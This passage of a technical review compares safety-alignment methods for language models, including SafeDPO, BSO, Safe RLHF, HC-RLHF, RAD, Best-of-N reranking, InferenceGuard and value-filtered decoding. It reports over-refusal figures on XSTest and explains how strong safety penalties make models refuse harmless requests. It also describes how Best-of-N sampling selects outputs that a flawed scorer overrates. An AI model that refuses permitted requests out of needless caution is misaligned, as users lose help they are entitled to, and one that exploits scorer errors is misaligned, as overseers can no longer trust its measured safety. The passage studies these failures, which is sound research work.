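Training with BSO could fail because it gives so much weight to mixed pairs, which have one safe and one unsafe response. At the start, a mixed pair counts about 200 times as much as a pair of safe responses when C = 5, but more than 3 × 10²⁰ times as much when C = 40. A larger C also prolongs the imbalance, because the model has to separate the two responses by a wider gap before the weight on a mixed pair falls. During that time, the model learns almost nothing from pairs of safe responses, which could otherwise keep its answers sensible.

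A related sweep supports this account. BSO has a second setting that controls how fast the weight on mixed pairs grows. With C fixed at 30, Nguyen and colleagues varied this setting from 0 to 1 and found that 0.2 worked best. At 0.6 and above, helpfulness and harmlessness both collapsed, which fits broken training better than excessive caution.

#### SafeDPO's margin

SafeDPO is less sensitive to its margin Δ. Kim and colleagues found that the harmless ratio stayed high at margins of 0, 2, 5, 10 and 20, but helpfulness fell at Δ = 50. They recommend values up to about 10.

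The size of each SafeDPO update on a mixed pair is proportional to

σ(Δ − u)

where u measures how far the model has already separated the two responses. At the start u is zero, so the factor is 0.5 with no margin and 0.99995 with Δ = 10. With Δ = 50 it stays near 1 until u approaches 50, which at β = 0.1 means a change in relative odds of about e⁵⁰⁰. The model won't get there in a normal training run, so training keeps pushing down the probability of unsafe responses at full strength. Kim and colleagues note that earlier work found this kind of update can make a model's text degenerate. The loss rewards lower probability for the unsafe response without specifying where the freed probability should go, and some of it can go to bad text.

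They also added the margin to ordinary DPO, to see whether it could make a model safe without SafeDPO's editing of the pairs.

| Training pairs | Δ | Helpfulness | Harmless ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness rankings | 0 | 10.00 | 38.60% |
| Helpfulness rankings | 10 | 9.18 | 51.63% |
| Helpfulness rankings without unsafe winners | 0 | 9.04 | 50.50% |
| Helpfulness rankings without unsafe winners | 10 | 8.82 | 62.13% |
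| Safety rankings | 0 | 1.04 | 76.82% |
| Safety rankings | 10 | 3.43 | 93.88% |
| SafeDPO | 10 | 4.86 | 97.24% |

The margin made all three versions of DPO safer, but none matched SafeDPO. When DPO was trained on the safety rankings, a stronger safety setting also more than tripled helpfulness. These rankings include pairs in which both responses are safe and the more cautious one wins, so ordinary DPO learns to prefer caution even when it isn't needed. The margin shifts the emphasis to pairs with a real safety difference, which is probably why the model became both safer and more helpful.

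### Over-refusal on XSTest

A penalty that is too strong often makes a model refuse harmless requests. Kim and colleagues tested seven fine-tuned models on XSTest. SACPO trains a model for helpfulness and then for safety, and P-SACPO is a variant of it.

| Method | Safe prompts refused, fully or partly | Harmless responses to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness rankings | 0% | 14.5% |
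| DPO without unsafe winners | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| P-SACPO | 1.2% | 84.5% |
| SACPO | 2.4% | 86.0% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| DPO on safety rankings | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

SafeDPO gave no harmful answers to the 200 unsafe prompts, while Safe RLHF gave 31. But SafeDPO also refused 31 of the 250 safe prompts, while Safe RLHF refused 8. Both differences are too large to be explained by the choice of test prompts. SACPO, P-SACPO and Safe RLHF differ from one another by only a few prompts, and these differences mean little.

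SafeDPO prevents some harmful answers but adds mistaken refusals, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how often suspicious-looking requests are really harmful. In XSTest, 44% of them are. If fewer than about 37% were harmful, SafeDPO would add more mistaken refusals than it prevented harmful answers. If only 5% were, it would add about 11 mistaken refusals for each harmful answer prevented. That many refusals could still be acceptable to prevent instructions on making a weapon, but too many to prevent a rude joke.

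### Why harmless requests get refused

A refusal can get a higher combined score than a full answer even when the request is harmless. Suppose a user asks how to kill an opponent in a video game. The full answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of −2, and a refusal has a reward of −1 and a cost of −3, because a refusal is about as safe as text can be. The answer scores 3 + 2λ and the refusal scores −1 + 3λ, so the refusal scores higher when λ is above 4. The answer is already safe enough, but the penalty still favors the refusal for being safer.

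Errors in the cost model can make the refusal win at much smaller weights. If the cost model gives the answer a cost of 2 because of the word "kill", the answer scores 3 − 2λ and loses to the refusal once λ exceeds 0.8. The larger the weight, the smaller the error needed to turn an answer into a refusal.

Pandit and colleagues argue that Safe RLHF's cost model misclassifies safe responses as unsafe. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock. The reply explains that this isn't realistic without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. People labelled the reply safe, but the cost model classified it as unsafe. On XSTest, the cost model accepted only 18 of the 250 responses that a Safe RLHF model gave to safe prompts, while people accepted 221.

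These figures probably exaggerate the problem. Pandit and colleagues found that the same cost model was correct on about 58% of 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF test data, while Dai and colleagues reported about 86% accuracy for their unified cost model. The two teams may have used different versions or thresholds. A wrong threshold alone would make the model look very inaccurate as a classifier without causing any refusals, because the choice between responses to the same prompt depends only on the differences in their costs.

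SafeDPO's refusals need a different explanation, because its ideal policy ranks safe responses only by helpfulness and so should prefer answering the question about the video game. Kim and colleagues suggest that a strict ban makes the model cautious whenever a harmless prompt resembles an unsafe one. The training data may contribute, since most of its prompts invite harmful responses. If refusals are repeatedly preferred to answers when a question contains "kill", the model could learn to associate the word with refusing, even when the question is harmless.

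#### Better answers instead of a different weight

If the model either complies fully or refuses flatly, changing λ can't help much, but training it to give careful partial answers can help.

OpenAI took this approach in 2025 with safe-completions, a form of safety training used for GPT-5. Earlier training taught models to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. In safe-completion training, the reward is based on the answer, and the model earns more for being as helpful as it can within the safety rules. If a request has both innocent and dangerous uses, the model can explain the general principles and leave out the operational details. The method still has to balance helpfulness against harm, but a penalty that is somewhat too strong should do less damage when the safer alternative is still a useful answer.

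### Which errors are easier to correct

Correcting a wrong weight or changing the limit takes much less work with Best-of-N than with fine-tuning. Safe RLHF reduces the risk of a wrong weight by adjusting λ during training, but it can't correct a badly chosen limit.

Training can also fail in ways that Best-of-N can't. In BSO, for example, an excessive setting made the model both less helpful and less safe. Token-level guidance that is too strong can degrade the text, but the developer can undo that by reducing the strength.

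Once a developer has fine-tuned a model, a penalty that was too strong is harder to correct than one that was too weak. If the penalty was too weak and the model gives a safe and helpful answer 30% of the time, there is a 99.9% chance that 20 independent samples include at least one such answer. Best-of-20 then has a good chance of fixing the problem, provided its scorers can recognise the right response. If the penalty was too strong and the model refuses a harmless request 99% of the time, the chance that 20 samples include a real answer is only 18%, regardless of λ.

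This is a reason to use a moderate penalty in training and add more at inference, provided that the developer has enough compute for the extra samples. It doesn't justify releasing an under-penalised model and waiting for complaints, because even a quick correction would come after users had received harmful answers.

A developer can also use inference-time reranking to prepare for fine-tuning. Reranking the scored calibration responses at dozens of penalty weights shows roughly where further gains in safety start to require large losses in helpfulness. The result is only a starting point for fine-tuning, but it could eliminate several of the training runs that a sweep like the one by Dai and colleagues requires.

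## What a calibrated weight does not guarantee

If calibration works as intended, λ* gives a developer the most helpful model whose harm is acceptable. The mathematics supports a narrower claim. Among all policies whose average cost is within the limit, the tilted policy at λ* has the best balance of reward and KL divergence. To get from there to an acceptable model, the developer also has to assume that:

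- average cost is the right thing to limit
- the scorers measure help and harm correctly
- the prompts and sampling in use resemble those in calibration
- one exchange rate between help and harm suits every prompt

### Limiting the average

In the three-response example, λ* brings the average cost to exactly the limit of 0, yet the model gives the full harmful answer 37% of the time, because the other two answers are safe enough to offset it. Safe RLHF and LARA both limit average cost, so fine-tuning and inference-time methods both have this problem, but in different forms. A model close to the tilted policy gives some users a harmful answer and others a safe one to the same prompt. Best-of-20 returns the same kind of answer to a given prompt almost every time, so it can be reliably harmful on a few prompts and still meet the limit if its answers to the rest are very safe.

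One remedy is to keep the calibration but set c to 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. The average cost is then the probability of an unsafe response, and the same search finds the λ that limits it to 1%. In the example, that λ is 5.47, and the model gives the partial answer 87% of the time and refuses 12% of the time. But this measure, like the harmless ratio, ignores how serious each unsafe response is, and it requires very accurate labels. A cost model that mislabels 14% of responses, as the one from Dai and colleagues does, can't verify a limit of 1%.

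#### High-confidence limits

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address a different weakness, which is that a model can meet the limit on the data at hand by luck. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside and fine-tunes on the others against a deliberately strict version of the limit:

measured average cost + K · (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ

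K increases with the confidence level the developer requires and decreases with the amount of data. HC-RLHF then tests the trained model on held-out prompts. It returns the model if the upper confidence bound on average cost is at most τ, and "No Solution Found" otherwise. The probability of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds τ is at most δ, which the developer chooses.

The guarantee still applies to an average. Suppose 4,000 test responses have the same spread of costs as the three-response example, and δ is 0.1. The safety margin is then about 0.03, so a model with a measured average cost of −0.03 passes a limit of 0. That model gives the harmful answer about 36% of the time instead of 37%.

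In 30 trials on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. Thirty trials without a failure are barely enough to rule out a failure rate above 10%, even if the trials were independent. On Llama-3.2-3B, with one run at each of five limits, HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF both met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. GPT-4 comparisons on 100 prompts favored HC-RLHF over Safe RLHF by 55 to 30 on helpfulness and 46 to 29 on harmlessness, with the rest tied.

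Safe RLHF uses a classification term to fix the zero of its cost scale. HC-RLHF deliberately leaves this term out, so a cost limit of 0 has no particular meaning in HC-RLHF. Some of the same people wrote LARA and describe its training in the same way, so LARA's zero is more likely to be arbitrary too.

The final test needs only scored responses, so a developer could run it on Best-of-20 as easily as on a fine-tuned model. It would be a useful addition to LARA, which picks a cautious λ but has no pass-or-fail check on fresh prompts.

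#### Limits on the whole distribution

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average cost with a comparison of whole cost distributions. Its fine-tuning method, RAD, sorts the costs of each model's responses from lowest to highest and compares the new model with the reference model at each percentile. If the new model's cost is no higher at any percentile, its distribution is safer in a strong sense that statisticians call first-order stochastic dominance.

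The tilted policy at λ* fails this comparison in the three-response example. It gives the harmful answer more often than the reference model (37% against 33%) and refuses less often (11% against 33%), so it is more harmful at some percentiles and safer at none. But passing the comparison would only show that a policy is no more harmful than the reference model at any percentile, and the reference model itself gives the harmful answer a third of the time.

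RAD therefore also requires the reductions in cost, summed across all percentiles, to reach a value κ, which was 10 in the experiments. The sum ignores any percentile at which cost rises. In a hypothetical case, a model could pass by lowering the cost of nine in ten responses by 12 points while raising the cost of the worst tenth by 20. The guarantee holds only if such increases disappear, which Chittepu and colleagues expect to happen towards the end of training.

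Developers can address this by weighting the percentiles. Equal weights give something close to a limit on the average. Putting all the weight on the worst tenth of responses limits their average cost, a measure known in finance as conditional value at risk. In the three-response example, a limit of 0 on the worst tenth would hold the harmful answer to about 3.3% of responses.

The results depend on the weighting. The table compares Safe RLHF with four versions of RAD, all trained from Qwen2.5-3B. GPT-4o-mini judged which model's answer was less harmful on HarmBench, whose prompts were not used in training.

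| Weighting | Safe responses on BeaverTails | HarmBench wins over Safe RLHF | HarmBench losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| One percentile only | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| Worst responses only | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Rising exponentially | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

Safe RLHF's share of safe responses was 93%, so two of these versions did slightly worse. HarmBench is the better evidence because the BeaverTails figures came from the same cost model used in training. But on HarmBench, the differences between training runs were nearly as large as the differences between methods. The version that weighted only the worst responses reduced their cost, but its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's, so a developer who limited only the average would have preferred Safe RLHF.

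Other teams share the criticism. In *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) object that Safe RLHF is neutral about risk. The method in *Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) lets the developer specify an improvement at any percentile.

### Trusting the scorers

Calibration takes r and c as given. If the cost model underrates some kind of harm, measured cost at λ* will be within the limit but real harm will exceed it. This problem affects both inference-time and fine-tuned penalties, and stronger optimisation makes it worse.

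Best-of-N sampling shows the mechanism most clearly. Suppose a scorer is right about 999 responses in 1,000 but rates the remaining one, which is harmful, above all the others. A single random sample is the harmful response 0.1% of the time. Best-of-20 returns it 2% of the time, and best-of-1,000 returns it 63% of the time.

A larger λ doesn't help if the error is in the cost model. If the model scores a harmful response's cost 3 points too low, the mistake adds 1.8 points to the combined score at λ = 0.605 and 52 points at λ = 17.373, the largest weight in LARA's sweep. At that weight, Best-of-N mostly selects responses with low predicted cost, including harmful ones whose cost the model underestimates.

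Huang and colleagues, in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove how the two effects of N combine. Compared with a target policy, the true reward that Best-of-N loses is at most, up to a constant,

R_max · C · log(R_max/ε) / N + √(N · ε²)

where R_max is the highest possible reward, and ε and C are again the scorer's typical error and the rarity of the target policy's responses under the reference model. The first term falls as N grows and good responses become more likely to turn up. The second rises, because overrated responses turn up more often too. Even at the ideal N, the worst-case loss shrinks only as ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves ε. For an ε of 0.01, that is about 0.046 instead of 0.01, leaving constants aside. A developer usually can't tell where the ideal N is, since finding it requires the true rewards.

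Their remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how much a high score can count. In place of the tilted policy's exponential, it multiplies a response's probability by

max(0, (score − b) / β)

where b is a cut-off chosen so that the multipliers average 1. Suppose that almost every response scores 0, and a one-in-a-million response scores 10 by mistake. At β = 1, the tilted policy multiplies the bad response's probability by about 22,000 and gives it 2.2% of the time. InferenceTimePessimism multiplies it by 11 and gives it about once in 90,000 answers.

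Huang and colleagues prove that this method achieves the best possible worst-case loss, up to a constant, if the developer sets β well. For any fixed β, extra samples also can't push performance below a certain level. But setting β well requires knowing C and ε, and in practice the developer has to tune β.

The tests of InferenceTimePessimism covered maths and knowledge questions, not safety. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Best-of-8,192 with a weak reward model left a small Microsoft model 5.6% less accurate than with a single answer, while InferenceTimePessimism made it 0.9% more accurate, a gain within the margin of error. With the largest of the four reward models, both methods raised accuracy by 12% to 13%. Choosing InferenceTimePessimism over Best-of-N therefore matters mainly when the reward model is poor, as a cost model may well be on an unfamiliar kind of harm.

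A developer who adopts it can't keep the old λ*. In the three-response example, applying these multipliers at λ = 0.447 and β = 1 produces the harmful answer 43% of the time, and the average cost is 0.26, above the limit of 0. The developer would have to recalibrate λ using the new policy instead of the tilted one.

Fine-tuning relies on the KL penalty for protection, since it has no N to keep small. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the KL-regularised policy can fall short of the best guarantee whatever the value of β. Developers can also collect more labels between rounds of fine-tuning, as in Safe RLHF, and use them to train the scorers on the mistakes that the model has started to exploit. Developers using Best-of-N could collect the same kind of labels on the responses it returns.

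### When use differs from calibration

A weight calibrated to keep average cost within a limit on one mix of prompts may not do so on another. Suppose that at λ* the average cost is −6 on harmless prompts and 2 on dangerous ones, and a quarter of the calibration prompts are dangerous. The overall average is −4. If half the prompts in use are dangerous, the same model with the same λ* has an average cost of −2, which breaks the limit.

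Chittepu and colleagues offer LARA's bootstrap as protection against this kind of mismatch, but it covers only a small part. Resampling 2,000 prompts shows how much the mix might vary by chance. In this example, the 97.5th percentile of the share of dangerous prompts is about 27%, so the cautious λ allows for 27%, not 50%. Resampling also can't produce a jailbreak that nobody had invented when the developer collected the prompts, or correct a scorer that scores it wrongly.

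The mismatch can also make λ* too strict. An ordinary service would receive a much milder mix of questions than BeaverTails contains, so a λ* calibrated on BeaverTails would be stricter than the limit requires and would make answers less helpful.

Both inference-time and fine-tuned penalties may work less well on prompts unlike those used to calibrate them. The HC-RLHF guarantee assumes that prompts don't change between training and use, and Chittepu and colleagues warn that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection. The effect of fine-tuning does carry over to unfamiliar prompts to some extent. In the RAD experiments, GPT-4o-mini judged Safe RLHF less harmful than the reference model on 68.1% of HarmBench prompts and more harmful on 11.5%. LARA has no comparable test on unfamiliar prompts.

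Best-of-N is easier to correct once the developer notices the change. If the new prompts are of familiar kinds, the developer can reweight the saved calibration prompts to match the new mix and repeat the search. It would also be sensible to do this in advance for the most dangerous plausible mix and use the resulting λ.

#### The number of samples

The sampling must also match calibration. Chittepu and colleagues argue for using at least as many samples as in calibration, because a smaller N keeps Best-of-N closer to the reference model and makes λ* too aggressive. This reasoning holds when selecting for reward increases harm. With one sample, there is nothing to select between, so the model behaves like the reference model and the penalty has no effect.

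If the limit is stricter than the reference model's average cost, drawing too few samples can instead violate the limit. In the three-response example, Best-of-2 cannot bring the average cost below −1.22 at any λ, while Best-of-4 can reach −1.77.

Following the rule doesn't guarantee that the system meets the limit either, because λ* is calculated for the tilted policy. For a limit of −1.4 in the same example, with β = 1, λ* is about 1.72. At that weight the partial answer has the highest combined score, so Best-of-20 returns it almost every time, and its cost of −1 exceeds the limit. Over thousands of prompts such jumps partly cancel out, and LARA's measured costs stayed within every feasible limit. But a developer should measure the average cost of the system as deployed, and shouldn't keep raising N as a precaution, since a larger N makes it more likely that the system selects an output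 the scorer has misjudged.

### One weight for every prompt

If the developer wants to limit average harm across prompts, the same λ is correct for a question about cooking and a question about poisons. Suppose that one prompt had a weight of 0.2 and another a weight of 1. The developer could make the first prompt's answers slightly safer, losing 0.2 points of the objective for each point of harm removed, and let the second prompt's answers become more harmful by the same amount, gaining 1 point for each point of harm added. Total harm would stay the same and the objective would improve. The developer could keep making this trade until the two weights were equal.

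The objection matters when each response must be acceptable by itself. With a fixed λ, a response to a dangerous prompt can be helpful enough to outweigh the safety penalty, while a response to a harmless prompt is still rewarded for needless extra safety. This problem affects fine-tuning, whether λ is fixed or adjustable, as much as Best-of-N. Fine-tuning can address it by banning unsafe responses, as SafeDPO does. Inference-time methods can also monitor the response during generation.

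#### InferenceGuard

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) introduces InferenceGuard, a method that gives each response its own safety budget. As the text grows, the method subtracts a harm score, which is never negative, from the budget. Suppose the budget is 10 and the text so far has used 7. A continuation that scores 5 would exceed the budget, so it gets a huge penalty however helpful it is. A continuation that scores 2 gets no penalty and is judged only on helpfulness.

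InferenceGuard samples several blocks of tokens and continues from the best ones. A small network uses the language model's internal state to predict whether the finished response will stay within the safety budget and how helpful it will be. If none of the blocks looks safe, the method samples again and excludes the tokens that the failed blocks used at the same positions.

The guarantee in the title applies to an ideal policy. The proof assumes that a response within budget exists, that the search finds the optimum, and that the cost function is correct. Scorer errors are therefore as much of a problem as before.

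On the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, with a budget of 10, InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of responses within budget on Alpaca-7B and 100% on Beaver-v3, a model that Safe RLHF had already tuned. Ji and colleagues compared it with several methods that use a fixed λ, including Best-of-N. As one would expect from a single weight, those methods had reasonable average costs but exceeded the budget on some responses, and lost reward by making safe answers safer. Best-of-N improved when it used the budget rule instead of λ, but it still did worse than InferenceGuard because it can't act until a response is finished.

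The safety rate favours InferenceGuard because it counts responses that stay within the budget, as measured by the cost model that guided the search. A method that penalises average cost does not optimise for this measure. A budget that only shrinks can also favour short answers. ARGS stayed safe in these tests largely by giving very short answers, which earned poor rewards. The perfect score on Beaver-v3 is still encouraging for developers who plan to combine fine-tuning with control at inference.

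#### Value-filtered decoding

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) addresses the opposite concern, that a safety method will alter answers that were already fine. The method estimates V, the probability that the response will be safe if the model continues as usual. The decoder accepts a token the model proposes if V is at least a threshold c. Otherwise the model proposes another, up to a set number of tries, after which the decoder takes the one with the highest V. On a harmless prompt, V should stay high throughout, so the answer is unchanged.

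If V is exact, there is a limit on how often the filter disturbs a response that would have been safe. Let p be the probability that the unfiltered model answers a prompt safely. The odds of an unsafe answer start at (1 − p)/p, and the filter acts only if they climb to more than (1 − c)/c. Among responses that end up safe, the odds don't rise on average as the text grows, and a standard inequality then bounds the chance of such a climb by the ratio of the two:

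chance of an unnecessary intervention ≤ (c / (1 − c)) · ((1 − p) / p)

For p = 0.95, the bound is 5.3% at c = 0.5 and 21% at c = 0.8. For a prompt that the model answers safely half the time, the bound at c = 0.5 is 100%, which is uninformative.

In practice, V is an estimate, so the formula may fail. Einbinder and colleagues therefore set c on a held-out collection of safe responses, so that the filter would interfere with at most a chosen share α of them. This restores the guarantee for prompts like those in the collection, and the measured interference rates stayed close to α. The guarantee does not limit how often unsafe answers get through.

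A filter is also somewhat robust to errors in V, because an error matters only if it moves a token across the threshold, whereas in controlled decoding every error changes the probabilities. The researchers added random noise to V and compared the two methods on three datasets at five noise levels. The filter gave a higher share of harmless answers in 14 of the 15 cases. Without added noise, the shares were 93.5% for the filter and 79.5% for controlled decoding on PKU-SafeRLHF, and 92.5% and 88.5% on BeaverTails, though the BeaverTails gap is within the margin of error.

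For the comparison that produced those safety figures, the researchers set α at 0.45 to 0.85, which allowed the filter to interfere with up to 85% of the safe responses on PKU-SafeRLHF. They also ran controlled decoding at the weakest strength they had tried elsewhere. A developer who wanted to leave 95% of safe answers alone would have to use a lower threshold and accept more unsafe answers.
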